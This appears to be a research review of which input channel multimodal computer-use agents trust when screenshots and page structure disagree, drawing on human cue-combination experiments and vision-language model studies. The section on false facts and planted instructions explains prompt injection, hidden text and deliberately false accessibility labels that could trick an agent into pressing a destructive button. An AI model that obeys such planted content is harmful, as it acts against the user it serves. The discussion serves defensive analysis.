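# Which input channel multimodal agents trust when screenshots and page text disagree

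## How an agent reads a page twice, and why the two readings differ

A computer-use agent is a program that lets an AI model operate a browser, phone or desktop for a user. The user asks for a result, such as a booked flight or a completed form, and the model works towards it by clicking, typing and scrolling. These models are multimodal, meaning that they accept images as well as text, so a developer can give them the screen as a screenshot or as page structure. Page structure is a text description of the elements on the screen, which browsers and operating systems already maintain for other purposes. Many agents get both.

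Usually the screenshot and the page text match, and it makes no difference which one the model relies on. When they differ, the model has to choose one, and the wrong choice can lead it to misread a price or click the wrong control. The choice also matters for security, because an attacker may be able to alter one and not the other.

### One step of an agent

OpenAI's current developer guide to computer use includes a sample page with a form for making visitor badges. The browser receives such a page as HTML and parses it into the DOM (document object model), a tree of all the page's elements and text, including elements it never displays. It uses the DOM and the page's style rules to build a layout tree, which records what to draw and where, and then paints the pixels from that tree. It also builds an accessibility tree for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. Cloudflare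 (2026), which sells remote browsers to agent developers, describes this tree as the roles, names, states, values and hierarchy of a rendered page. Operating systems keep similar trees. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) lists separate interfaces for Windows, macOS and Android, each with its own conventions.

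The agent's program takes a screenshot, writes one of the trees out as text ("serializes" it), or does both, and sends the result to the model with the user's request. The model returns an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats with whatever the screen then shows.

The badge form has one button, and it looks different by each route:

```
HTML:                     <button id="save">Create badge</button>
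Element list:             {"ref": "save", "role": "button", "label": "Create badge"}
Accessibility-tree line:  button "Create badge" [ref_2]
Screenshot:               a small rectangle of pixels with "Create badge" drawn on it
```

The HTML (with a script attribute removed) and the element list come from OpenAI's sample. The tree line follows the format in *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the tool its Claude models use to control a browser. The "ref" identifies an element, so the model can specify a click on ref_2 and the program looks up the element. A model that has only the screenshot must give a position in pixels instead.

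In OpenAI's sample, the developer typed the label "Create badge" by hand into the code that returns the element list, rather than having the code read it from the page. If the site renamed the button, the screenshot would change but the list would not. This is harmless in a teaching sample, and production tools do read the label from the page. But one program always produces the page structure, using rules about what to report, and a different program produces the pixels, so the two are not guaranteed to agree.

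### What each channel carries

A screenshot gives a model useful cues about layout, colour, size, grouping and which elements lie on top of others. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers, expect an agent to treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link. They also note that a screenshot can show where a button sits without showing where it leads or what it triggers. A screenshot covers only the part of the page in view, and shrinking it to fit a model's size limit can make small text unreadable. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the desktop counterpart to its browser tool, describes a zoom action for small text such as file names and tab titles.

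The DOM has the opposite fault of containing far too much. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent, describes a single text field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. The accessibility tree represents the same field in two entries, a heading and a text box. Developers like the tree largely for this brevity and for its exact references. The tree can also help the model complete tasks. In *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B completed 7.0% of 358 desktop tasks from screenshots alone and 15.6% from the accessibility tree as plain text. Both rates are low, and the model was chosen because it can run locally, so its results are a poor guide to how the strongest current models read screenshots.

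What the tree leaves out depends on how the page was built. Vardanyan gives the examples of Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, which draw most of their interface on a canvas, a single element whose contents the browser treats as a picture, so the individual cells and buttons have no entries. Anthropic also lists embedded video, remote-desktop windows, some very long lists and frames loaded from other sites. Sometimes an element has an entry, but the entry contains nothing useful. *Vision Mode*, part of the documentation for the widely used browser-automation library Playwright, gives the example of a gear icon with no name in the tree, which the model has to find in a screenshot and click by position.

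Chromium's *Annotated Page Content (APC)* describes a text format between the two, which Chrome builds from the layout tree, so it omits elements the page never renders. Each entry includes the coordinates of its box, so a program can match it to a region of the screenshot. Leaving out unrendered elements removes one large source of mismatch, but others remain because fully transparent or covered elements still have a place in the layout. Canvas, vector graphics and video are missing from this format too.

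### What current agents receive

Some agents get only screenshots, some get only structure, and some get both. Which input an agent gets can depend on the setup rather than the model. *SCIENCEBOARD* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, provides text-only, screenshot-only and combined observations within the same environment.

Developer documentation published in 2026 shows all three types in use. Google's *Computer use* and Playwright's *Snapshots* add two more tools to the comparison. The first covers Google's Gemini models. The second covers Playwright MCP, which connects any model to a browser through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models outside tools.

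| Tool | What the model receives | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser use | Accessibility tree, page text and screenshots, each on request | Both |
| Anthropic, computer use | Screenshots of the desktop | Screenshot only |
| OpenAI, ComputerToolset | Screenshots | Screenshot only |
| OpenAI, BrowserToolset | Page text and a list of controls, plus images if the developer's code returns them | Structure, or both |
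| Google, computer use | A screenshot and the page's address | Screenshot only |
| Playwright MCP | Accessibility tree, with a screenshot on request | Structure by default |

These types can overlap. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different arrangement, in which the model writes short scripts that control the browser or desktop and return text or images. In a browser, such a model can use a screenshot at one step and query the DOM at the next. Anthropic lets developers enable its browser and desktop tools together.

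Agents that use both the page tree and screenshots usually don't receive them at the same time. Claude chooses when to request each one, and Anthropic advises reading the tree first because it often costs less. The two readings may therefore come from different moments, with clicks in between.

Finished consumer products can be harder to classify. In October 2025, Vardanyan had to infer that OpenAI's Atlas browser worked mainly from screenshots because it kept missing the small squares in calendar widgets. (OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.) To find out which channel an agent trusts, researchers first need to know which channels it receives, and for a closed product that may take a separate experiment.

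### Where the disagreements come from

Pages keep changing while an agent reads them. A program that copies a page's structure and takes a screenshot two seconds later may record two different states of the page, in which case the copy of the structure is stale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, sent a crawler over 38 live production websites and collected 225 elements whose structure disagreed with the rendered page, though nobody had edited anything. Some were tickers, clocks and counters whose captured value was out of date within seconds. The structure was the older reading because the crawler saved the DOM before taking the screenshot; reversing the order would have made the screenshot older. Google's sample code waits for the page to load and then for one more second before it takes the next screenshot, which gives a slow page time to settle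 but would not help with a price that updates every second.

The tools guard against part of this problem. References in Playwright's snapshots are valid only until the page changes, and clicking an old one returns an error. Anthropic asks developers to return a similar error because its service cannot detect stale references. But these errors appear only when the model tries to act on the page, so a model that reads a share price from an old tree and reports it to the user gets no warning.

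Sloppy labelling is the next cause, and the mismatches it creates last longer than a few seconds. Page authors can give an element an "aria-label", a name meant for screen readers, which replaces the visible text in the accessibility tree. Nothing forces them to update the label when the visible text changes. The collection by Zhang and colleagues includes mismatches of this sort, and others in which an element's "title", the text that pops up under the mouse pointer, disagrees with what is on the screen. They count a pair as a mismatch only if neither string contains the other, so a button that reads "Search" and is labelled "Search products" passes as consistent. The 225 cases were collected to test models, so they don't show how often live pages disagree.

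Labels can also be missing or separated from the fields they describe. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons controlling date pickers and dropdowns, even in well-known form builders, and help text at the very end of the page's code with no link to the field it explains.

There are good figures for hidden elements, but they come from Android. *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Tragut and colleagues, 2022) describes CLAY, a dataset of 59,555 human-annotated app screens, each stored as a screenshot with its layout tree. Zhang and colleagues report from this data that 10.6% of the structure nodes have no valid visual counterpart, and that 37.4% of screens contain at least one such ghost node. These numbers imply that ghost nodes cluster. If the affected screens hold about as many nodes as the rest, roughly 28% (10.6 / 37.4) of the nodes on an affected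 screen describe nothing a user can see.

That estimate deserves some caution. The screens come from Rico, a public collection released in 2017, and Android apps have changed since. Zhang and colleagues also found the annotators' flags so noisy that they limited their own tests to nodes that every auditor confirmed were absent from the screen. And the figures describe raw layouts, before an agent's program filters them.

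How well the filtering works depends on the developer's code. Under Anthropic's specification, a default page read returns only visible elements, and the model is told this, but the service does not enforce it. If a hidden element slips through, the model sees it in a list that it has been told contains only visible elements.

Elements can also be present and correctly labelled but still out of reach. A modal dialog, such as a request for consent to cookies, blocks the rest of the page until the user deals with it. This is obvious on the screen, but Takeshita and colleagues point out that the plain-text accessibility tree many agents read lists the dialog's buttons and the page's buttons at the same level. Every entry may be accurate, but the tree doesn't show that one group blocks the other. In their example, a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page. The agent that read the tree did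 not recognize that the dialog was in the way and kept trying to use the controls behind it. The agent that read screenshots recognized the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps.

The agent succeeded when given a rewritten tree that set the dialog apart. This is one case with one model, and separating out dialogs did not raise the overall success rate when the researchers tested that change alone (13.4%, against 15.6% for the ordinary tree). The failure is probably still real, since Vardanyan describes the same clicks on background elements in a production system.

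Overlays can also cause the opposite error. Kulikowski and More warn web developers against transparent overlays because an agent's visual analysis may discard the content beneath them, even when a person can see it.

Some words exist only as pixels, such as a price inside a banner, the figures on a chart, or the text of a scanned letter. The page's structure has at most an entry for the image, perhaps with alternative text that the page's author wrote. That text may be missing or out of date, or may describe the picture without giving the words in it. An agent that reads only the structure has to rely on the author's description of the image.

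Someone can also create any of these mismatches on purpose. A dishonest site owner, or an outsider who can add content to an honest site, can write a false label, put text where people will not see it, or put words in an image where an agent that reads only the page's structure will not find them. Hidden text and altered fonts are the best-known examples.

### False facts and planted instructions

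Prompt injection occurs when a model takes text or images in untrusted content as instructions. It works because the user's request and the page's content both reach the model as input, and the model has to work out which parts to act on. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions found in a page even when they conflict with the user's. OpenAI tells developers to treat whatever is on the screen as untrusted, and not to count it as permission or let it override the user.

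*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study of browser agents, notes that an agent's input type determines what it can see and therefore which attacks can reach it. An agent that has only screenshots cannot read an instruction hidden in an attribute that the browser never displays, and one that reads only the DOM will normally miss words drawn into an image. Agents that combine the channels are more flexible, but Shapira and colleagues count the extra channel as extra attack surface.

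Obeying an instruction is a different failure from believing a false fact, and experiments on channel trust need to measure the two separately. Suppose the screen shows a hotel room at $90 and the page structure lists it at $40. A model that answers "$40" has relied on the structure, but it has not obeyed an instruction. Now suppose the structure also contains an instruction to open another website. The same model might repeat the false price and ignore the instruction if it was trained to distrust instructions in web pages but not prices. So a high rate of relying on the structure for facts does not by itself show that a model will obey instructions placed there.

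An attacker can mislead an agent with a false fact, without planting an instruction. If the tree gives the name "Continue" to a button that reads "Delete account" on the screen, an agent that trusts the tree may press it while doing its task. Anthropic runs classifiers over what its browser tool returns, and Google offers an optional scan of screenshots, but both are meant to detect planted instructions rather than false labels. An agent that works from screenshots alone would avoid this mistake because it never receives the false name. For the same reason, it cannot detect the attack, as Zhang and colleagues observe of threats that never render.

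## How people weigh conflicting senses, and the same test run on models

When a button reads "Delete account" in the screenshot but "Continue" in the accessibility tree, whether an agent clicks it depends on how much weight the agent gives the tree. Researchers can't measure that weight when the two sources agree, because either one would lead to the same click. Perception scientists have the same problem with people. Someone holding a cup both sees and feels its size, and the two sizes match, so researchers can't tell from the person's size estimate how much they relied on each sense.

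Experimenters can test which source of information, or cue, a person relies on by creating a cue conflict. They alter one cue so that two cues about the same thing point to different answers. The response then shows which cue the person followed, or where between the two answers they settled.

### A square that looked half its size

In 1964 the psychologists Rock and Victor had people grip a 25 mm plastic square through a silk cloth while looking at it for five seconds through a lens that shrank it. The cloth hid their hands, and they noticed nothing unusual. By sight alone, people judged the shrunken square to be about 15.8 mm. Rock and Victor then asked the people who had both seen and held the square to find one of the same size by touch, from a hidden set. The squares they chose averaged 16.2 mm, much closer to the size they had seen than to the real 25 mm.

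These figures give a cue weight, which is one cue's share of the influence on the answer. Assuming touch alone would have given 25 mm, the average answer moved 8.8 mm of the 9.2 mm from touch to sight, so vision's weight was 0.96. According to *Vision and Touch* in Scientific American, vision "completely dominates touch and even shapes it".

Hershberger and Misceo (1996), in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size*, objected that nobody had given the participants a reason to notice what they felt. The participants might have looked at the square, ignored their fingers, and later used touch only to find a match for the size they remembered seeing. Hershberger and Misceo describe a 1966 study by Klein in which young people judged a mismatched peg by touch four times in a row, so they knew to attend to what they felt. In the oldest group, aged about 18, vision's weight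 was only 0.14.

Hershberger and Misceo then used the shrinking lens again with 72 college students. Students who had to choose a match by touch relied mostly on touch, and those who chose from squares on a wall relied mostly on sight. The result was the same when students learned which kind of match to make only after they had examined the square.

So the way people have to answer can affect which cue they follow, and the same may be true of agents. An agent that must name its target by a reference such as ref_2 has to take that reference from the page structure, whatever the screenshot shows.

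### Why the more precise cue should count for more

Rock and Victor's result suggested a fixed ranking of the senses, with vision at the top. In the theory that has largely replaced this idea, a cue's weight depends on its precision in the task at hand. Ernst (2006) gives two reasons for using redundant cues. One can stand in when the other is missing or degraded, and the two together can give a more reliable estimate than either alone. The gain in reliability depends on the weights, and a short calculation finds the best ones.

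Suppose that two cues give estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity. Each is right on average but has random errors, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of the other. Give the first cue a weight of w and the second the rest:

```
estimate = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂
variance = w²·σ₁² + (1 − w)²·σ₂²
```

The best w is the one that makes the variance smallest. Setting the derivative of the second line to zero gives 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, and therefore:

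```
w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)
smallest variance = σ₁²·σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)
```

One divided by the variance is a cue's reliability, so each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability.

If one cue reads 100 with a standard deviation of 1 and a second reads 110 with a standard deviation of 2, their variances are 1 and 4, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102, with a variance of 0.8. The first cue alone has a variance of 1, so adding the second improves the estimate even though it has twice the standard deviation.

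If the errors are also normally distributed, 102 is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes this pair of readings most probable. The rule doesn't favor vision, which would get a weight of 0.96 only if the standard deviation of its errors were about one-fifth that of touch.

### A ridge that people could see and feel

In their review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, Ghosh and Butler (2026) credit Marc Ernst and Martin Banks with showing in 2002 that adults combine cues as this rule predicts. Ernst and Banks had four observers judge the height of a simulated raised bar, on average 55 mm. The observers saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional image made of random dots, and reached for it with one hand hidden beneath the mirror. Two force-feedback devices, one for the index finger and one for the thumb, pushed back wherever the bar had a surface,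 so a computer could give the eyes one height and the fingers another.

The experimenters made vision less reliable by shifting the dots at random towards or away from the observer. They used four noise levels, from none to 200% of the 3 cm step between the bar and its background. They added no noise to touch.

The first stage measured each sense alone. Observers saw or felt two bars, one after the other, for a second each, and reported which was taller. The experimenters used the answers to calculate a threshold, the difference in height at which people picked the taller bar 84% of the time. A smaller threshold means a more precise sense. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the bar's height, or nearly 5 mm, while the threshold for vision rose from 4% with noise-free dots to 20% with the noisiest.

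Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so squared thresholds can replace the variances in the rule. With clean dots, vision's predicted weight is 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or 0.82. At the highest noise level, it is 0.15.

In the second stage, the seen and felt heights of a bar differed by up to 6 mm. Observers compared this bar with consistent bars, whose seen and felt heights were equal, and the experimenters looked for the consistent bar that seemed equally tall. For example, if a bar with a seen height of 58 mm and a felt height of 52 mm seemed as tall as a consistent bar of 57 mm, vision's weight would be (57 − 52) / (58 − 52), or 0.83.

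The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. Vision dominated when the dots were clean and touch dominated when they were very noisy, so a single rule produced both outcomes. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so observers set their weights during the one second that the bar was present. They got no feedback, and when questioned afterwards, none had noticed a conflict.

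The rule also predicts that people will judge height more precisely with both senses than with either one alone, and they did, by about the predicted amount. That result rules out the possibility that people simply switched between the senses from trial to trial. Someone who went by sight on 80% of trials and by touch on the other 20% would also have an average visual weight of 0.8, but would judge height less consistently than someone who used the better sense every time.

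### A bias towards vision

In a different task, people departed from the rule in a consistent direction. Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, asked ten people where an event occurred. Each wore a head-mounted display that showed a bump made of random dots, and headphones that played a burst of noise from a simulated direction. After measuring sight and hearing separately, the researchers placed the bump 1.5° left of centre and the sound 1.5° right. They degraded the picture in five steps, scattering from 10% to 62% of the dots.

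The experiment tested two theories. If people rely entirely on the sense that is usually better, here vision, their answers should stay with the bump however poor the picture becomes. If they use a weighted average of the two senses, their answers should drift towards the sound as the picture gets worse. The answers did drift, and vision's weight fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5. But people consistently relied on vision more than their results with each sense alone warranted.

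An integration bias is a tendency to give one channel more weight than the strength of its evidence justifies. To find one, an experimenter has to measure how well the person does with each cue alone, because the same weight can be right for one person and wrong for another. For example, a visual weight of 0.8 is correct for someone whose sight is twice as precise as their hearing, but too high for someone whose senses are equally good.

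Battaglia and colleagues made the theory fit by adding a prior, an expectation held before any evidence arrives, that vision was less variable than the trials had shown. They fitted the prior to the same data, so the good fit does not show that the prior would work elsewhere. They suggest testing it on other stimuli.

### When the cues come from different sources

The formula for the combined variance has a more basic problem: it does not include x₁ or x₂, so the variance is 0.8 whether the readings are 100 and 110 or 100 and 1,000. If both cues describe the same thing, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only √(1 + 4), or about 2.2. Noise alone would produce a gap of 10 or more less than once in 100,000 times, so an observer who gets such readings should suspect that they describe two different things.

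Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built that suspicion into the theory. Their ideal observer first works out how likely it is that the two cues have one source, using Bayes' rule:

```
P(one source | readings) = P(readings | one source) × P(one source) / P(readings)
```

It then computes two estimates, one that combines the cues and one that keeps them apart, and averages the two according to that probability. For the two cues in the earlier example, suppose that one source and two sources are equally likely beforehand, and that separate sources could lie anywhere in a range of 100 units. The more precise cue then affects the other one as follows:

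| Gap between the readings | Probability of one source | Share of the gap by which the first cue moves the second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |

If the observer were certain that both signals came from one source, the last column would be 0.8 in every row. At a gap of 10 it is practically zero, so the estimates stay at about 100 and 110 instead of merging at the compromise of 102.

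Körding and colleagues tested the theory with a laboratory version of ventriloquism. Nineteen people saw a brief visual signal, heard a tone, or both, each at one of five positions, and pressed buttons to report where each had been. The farther apart the signal and the tone were, the less the signal shifted where people located the tone. The causal model, which had four adjustable numbers, accounted for 97% of the variance in the answers. One of those numbers, the probability before any evidence that the signal and the tone shared a source, came out at only 0.28. A model that always merged the cues accounted for 56% of the variance. A model that never merged them fitted much better than that, but it could not explain why the signal affected where people located the tone.

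People shift gradually from merging signals to separating them. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) describes partial merging at intermediate distances, as in the middle row of the table. Researchers have since applied causal inference to other illusions, and *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* (2026) lists the rubber hand illusion among them.

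If a screenshot of a web page shows $90 and the page's tree lists $40, the two are too far apart for noise to explain, because both numbers are perfectly legible. One of them must be out of date, mislabelled or false. Körding's participants could report two separate positions, but an agent asked for the price of a room has to give one number, so it still has to choose which source to use.

### A marker on a ruled line

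Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, applied the method to six vision-language models with openly available weights. These models take images and text and answer in text. Each had to estimate the position of a red marker on a line from 0 to 1 with tick marks like a ruler's.

One cue was the picture, which Xie and Alanwar made less reliable in six steps by spreading the marker into a wider and wider blob and adding noise to the pixels. The other was a sentence that gave the marker's position at six levels of precision. The most precise level gave an exact value, and the others gave an interval ("between a and b"), the widest covering half the line. Each model had 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations of picture and sentence levels. On conflict trials, the positions given by the sentence and the picture differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

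As in the human experiments, each model also did the task with the picture alone and with the sentence alone, 200 times per level. Its errors in these trials determined the weights that an ideal observer with the same errors would use. A regression estimated the model's actual weights from how much its answers shifted with the marker and with the midpoint of the interval.

The slope measures how much a model's image weight changes as the ideal weight changes. It is 1 if the image weight rises exactly as much as the ideal weight, and 0 if the image weight does not change with reliability.

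Xie and Alanwar used two ideal observers because the inverse-variance rule does not quite fit an interval. The rule treats the interval as a bell curve centred on the midpoint, but "between 0.40 and 0.60" makes 0.50 no more likely than 0.42 and rules out 0.65. The second observer treats every value inside the interval as equally likely and every value outside it as impossible. If the picture gives 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the bell-curve observer moves to about 0.453, towards the midpoint. The second observer moves only to about 0.445, because the interval excludes values below 0.40.

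| Model | Slope, bell-curve ideal | Slope, literal ideal | Literal ideal, no instruction to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Every slope is positive, so all six models gave the picture more weight when it deserved more. Compared with the literal observer, which fits the wording of the sentence better, all six adjusted too little. The choice of ideal greatly affects how good a model looks, since two models are almost perfect by the first standard but fall clearly short by the second.

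The last column comes from a run in which the prompt no longer told the models to combine the sources. Three slopes rose noticeably, so the shortfall did not arise simply because the models needed to be told to use both cues. The change also shows that the weights describe a model with a particular prompt, and Xie and Alanwar count the prompt as part of the stimulus.

A model can also have a slope near 1 and still be biased. If it gave the picture 0.2 too little weight in every combination, its slope would be exactly 1. Across the six models, the average weight on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, so the models generally relied too much on the sentence, whereas Battaglia's participants relied too much on vision.

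Models did not always favour the text. When the picture was clean and the sentence gave an exact value, Qwen3-VL-32B put 0.70 of its weight on the picture. It should have relied almost entirely on the sentence, because a model can copy an exact number without error. When the ruler was removed from the picture and the marker was hard to place, five models gave the picture an average weight between 0.00 and 0.07, while the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20.

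Poor reading ability may partly explain the lowest slopes. Idefics3 and Phi-4-multimodal read the ruler worst and fell furthest short of the ideal. They are also the only two of the six not built on a Qwen language model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor reading from that of some other difference between the model families.

### Why an average weight can hide switching

Between 39% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. Some of that copying was correct, because in a sixth of the combinations the sentence gave an exact value and the best answer was to repeat it. But this accounts for at most 17 percentage points. In many of the remaining cases, the models appear to have taken the number from the text without using the picture.

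The regression cannot distinguish a model that averages the two cues from one that switches between them. Suppose the marker is at 0.50 in the picture, the midpoint given in the text is 0.60, and the regression gives the picture a weight of 0.3. A model that averages the cues answers 0.57 every time. A model that copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the picture on the other 30% answers either 0.60 or 0.50, but its answers also average 0.57. Xie and Alanwar conclude that a weight of 0.3 often results from this kind of switching.

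The spread of the answers distinguishes combining the cues from switching between them, as it did for the ridge. With cues of 100 and 110, a person or model that followed the first on 80% of trials and the second on 20% would average 102, just like the ideal observer, but the variance would be 17.6 instead of 0.8. Most of that variance (16) comes from jumping between two values 10 apart, and the other 1.6 is the ordinary error of whichever cue is in use. Xie and Alanwar ran the models at a setting that always picks the most probable next word, so the jumps would come from differences between trials, and repeating the same trial might not reveal them.

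An agent on a web page can usually only switch between the two sources. If the screen shows $90 and the tree says $40, no sensible agent reports $75, the weighted average if the screenshot had a weight of 0.7. It reports one price or the other, so a weight of 0.7 can only mean that it reports the tree's price on 30% of such pages. Each of those answers is completely wrong, even though the average suggests a mild influence. A share of trials is therefore a more useful measure, such as the structure-following rate, which is how often the agent gives the value in the page structure. Researchers who want a formula for such choices can model the log-odds of following one source over the other instead of an average.

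Switching, or following one cue and dropping the other, is correct under causal inference if the cues have separate sources. Xie and Alanwar's prompts stated that both cues described the same marker, which in principle removes that justification. But on 39% of the conflict trials, the marker in the picture lay outside the stated interval, so the two cues could not both be right. The literal ideal observer then answers just inside the edge of the interval nearest the marker, so a model that copies the interval's midpoint still differs from it.

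### Accurate models that weigh cues badly

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had already tested nine models on related questions in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick. Three of their tasks came as both text and image: placing a marker on a line, comparing the lengths of two lines, and judging the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The text version was a drawing made of typed characters for the first two tasks and a detailed description of the path for the third. A fourth, estimating how long a conversation had lasted, used only text.

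Here the text and the image described the same stimulus and did not contradict each other. Ma and colleagues inferred how much weight a model gave each input by comparing its answers to both inputs with its answers to each alone. They blurred only the images. Xie and Alanwar also varied the text's reliability, so they could test whether a model detects when its text has become vague.

On the line-length task, many of the models relied less on the image once it was blurred, as the rule requires. GPT-5 Mini was very accurate but still got the weights wrong. On the winding path, its error from text alone was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the error of always guessing the middle of the range. Its error from the image alone was 0.2, the lowest of the nine models but twenty times its error from text. If those errors are treated as standard deviations, the image should have a weight of about 0.0025.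 The image still affected GPT-5 Mini's combined answers and made them less accurate than they could have been.

The same model, GPT-5 Mini, had the highest total of the nine models on a separate measure, Ma and colleagues' Bayesian Consistency Score, with 11.9 out of a possible 15 across the three tasks. The score records whether a model leans more on its prior expectations when it should, such as when the image gets blurry. But it counts only the direction of a change, not its size, and it compares the current input with prior expectations, not text with image. A model can therefore score well and still give a poor channel far too much influence.

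Llama-4 Maverick did better than the inverse-variance rule, which is optimal only under certain assumptions, including that errors follow a bell curve and that each cue has one fixed weight. A model can beat any fixed average if it gives a cue less weight in the cases where that cue is likely to be wrong. Consistent with this, a flexible statistical model that allows the weights to change predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better than a weighted average did. A departure from the rule is therefore not necessarily an error, and accuracy must be measured to tell whether it helped.

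Neither study includes a current leading model. Ma and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could and told the models to return only a number. An agent that reasons before acting might detect a conflict and recheck its inputs, so these figures are a weak guide to how today's best agents would behave.

### When training makes a cue redundant

Xie and Alanwar also tested conflicting inputs on models that act rather than only estimate a position. These models control a simulated robot arm, and they receive camera images and a written instruction. Xie and Alanwar started the robot in the scene for one task and gave it the instruction for another task possible in that scene.

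Whether one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, followed a swapped instruction depended on its training tasks. In one set, ten goals shared a single scene, so only the instruction could identify the task. There the robot carried out the swapped instruction on 97% of trials. In another set, the instructions were just as clear, but each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the layout alone identified the task. There the robot followed the swapped instruction on 0 to 1% of trials and almost always did the task that matched the layout.

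No version of the reliability rule predicts that a model would ignore a perfectly readable cue in this way. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that training teaches a model to use a cue only as far as it adds information the other cues lack. A second robot model, π0.5, gave more mixed results on the tasks whose layouts reveal what to do. It followed the swapped instruction on 28% of trials, did the task the layout implied on 30%, and completed neither on 42%, so how a model is trained also matters.

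Xie and Alanwar tried to produce the effect deliberately, but failed. They took the training set in which only the instruction had identified the task and painted a coloured square into every image, with one colour for each task. If a model simply learned whatever cue predicts the task, it should have begun to follow the square. The model trained on these images still followed a conflicting instruction on 92% of trials, against 93% for a model trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar think the model never needed to learn the new cue because it could already use instructions.

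Screenshots and page structure nearly always agree on ordinary pages, so for many tasks an agent gains little from using both. If web agents learn as these robot models did, an agent could learn to rely on whichever channel its model could already use when training began. High accuracy on ordinary pages would not reveal this, because both channels would give the same answer there.

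## How vision-language models weigh a passage against an image

An agent reads page structure as text, so tests that pair a written passage with a conflicting image suggest how it might handle a page structure that contradicts the screenshot. Two research groups published such tests in 2025 and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. One found that models follow text too readily, while the other found that several models lean towards the image.

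### Blind faith in text, or in images

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematics problems and web pages. For a question about a photograph, for example, GPT-4o wrote one passage supporting the correct answer and another supporting a wrong one. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

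Deng and colleagues called the general tendency of models to trust text over images "blind faith in text". Their main measure, the text preference ratio, covers only questions on which a model gives one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. It is the share of text answers among all the answers that match either source. When the passage about a photograph was misleading, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 83% for Claude Haiku, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Haiku's ratio was 87% when the passage was correct, so it hardly distinguished correct passages from misleading ones.

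The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the harm. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29%, yet misleading passages cut its accuracy on photographs from 86% to 51%.

The test on web pages comes closest to an agent's situation. Models had to identify a page's brand from its screenshot and HTML text. In the misleading condition, the HTML contained false brand names, as a phishing site's might. The ratio was about 1% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet but 60% for the open-weight model Molmo-7B-D, whose accuracy fell from 87% to 41%. "Blind faith" is therefore a poor description of the strongest models in the study, at least on this task. Claude Sonnet followed the text more often on mathematics problems, where its ratio was 29%.

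Phi-3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image in the prompt, and agent developers also have to choose this order. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text only lowered its average ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, and after training on 1,000 examples with helpful, misleading and irrelevant passages, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 71% of the photograph questions correctly despite a misleading passage, up from 29%.

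Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found a different pattern in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* They paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog captioned as a cat, and asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, so the image interfered with the text more than the reverse. Deng and colleagues could not have found this because they never asked a model to report the text.

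A third model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tended to follow the image in one collection and the caption in another. Despite the false captions, it correctly named the object in 92% of the photographs in the Pascal VOC collection, but in only 34.5% of those in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are just 32 pixels square, so the model may have followed the caption because the images contain little detail.

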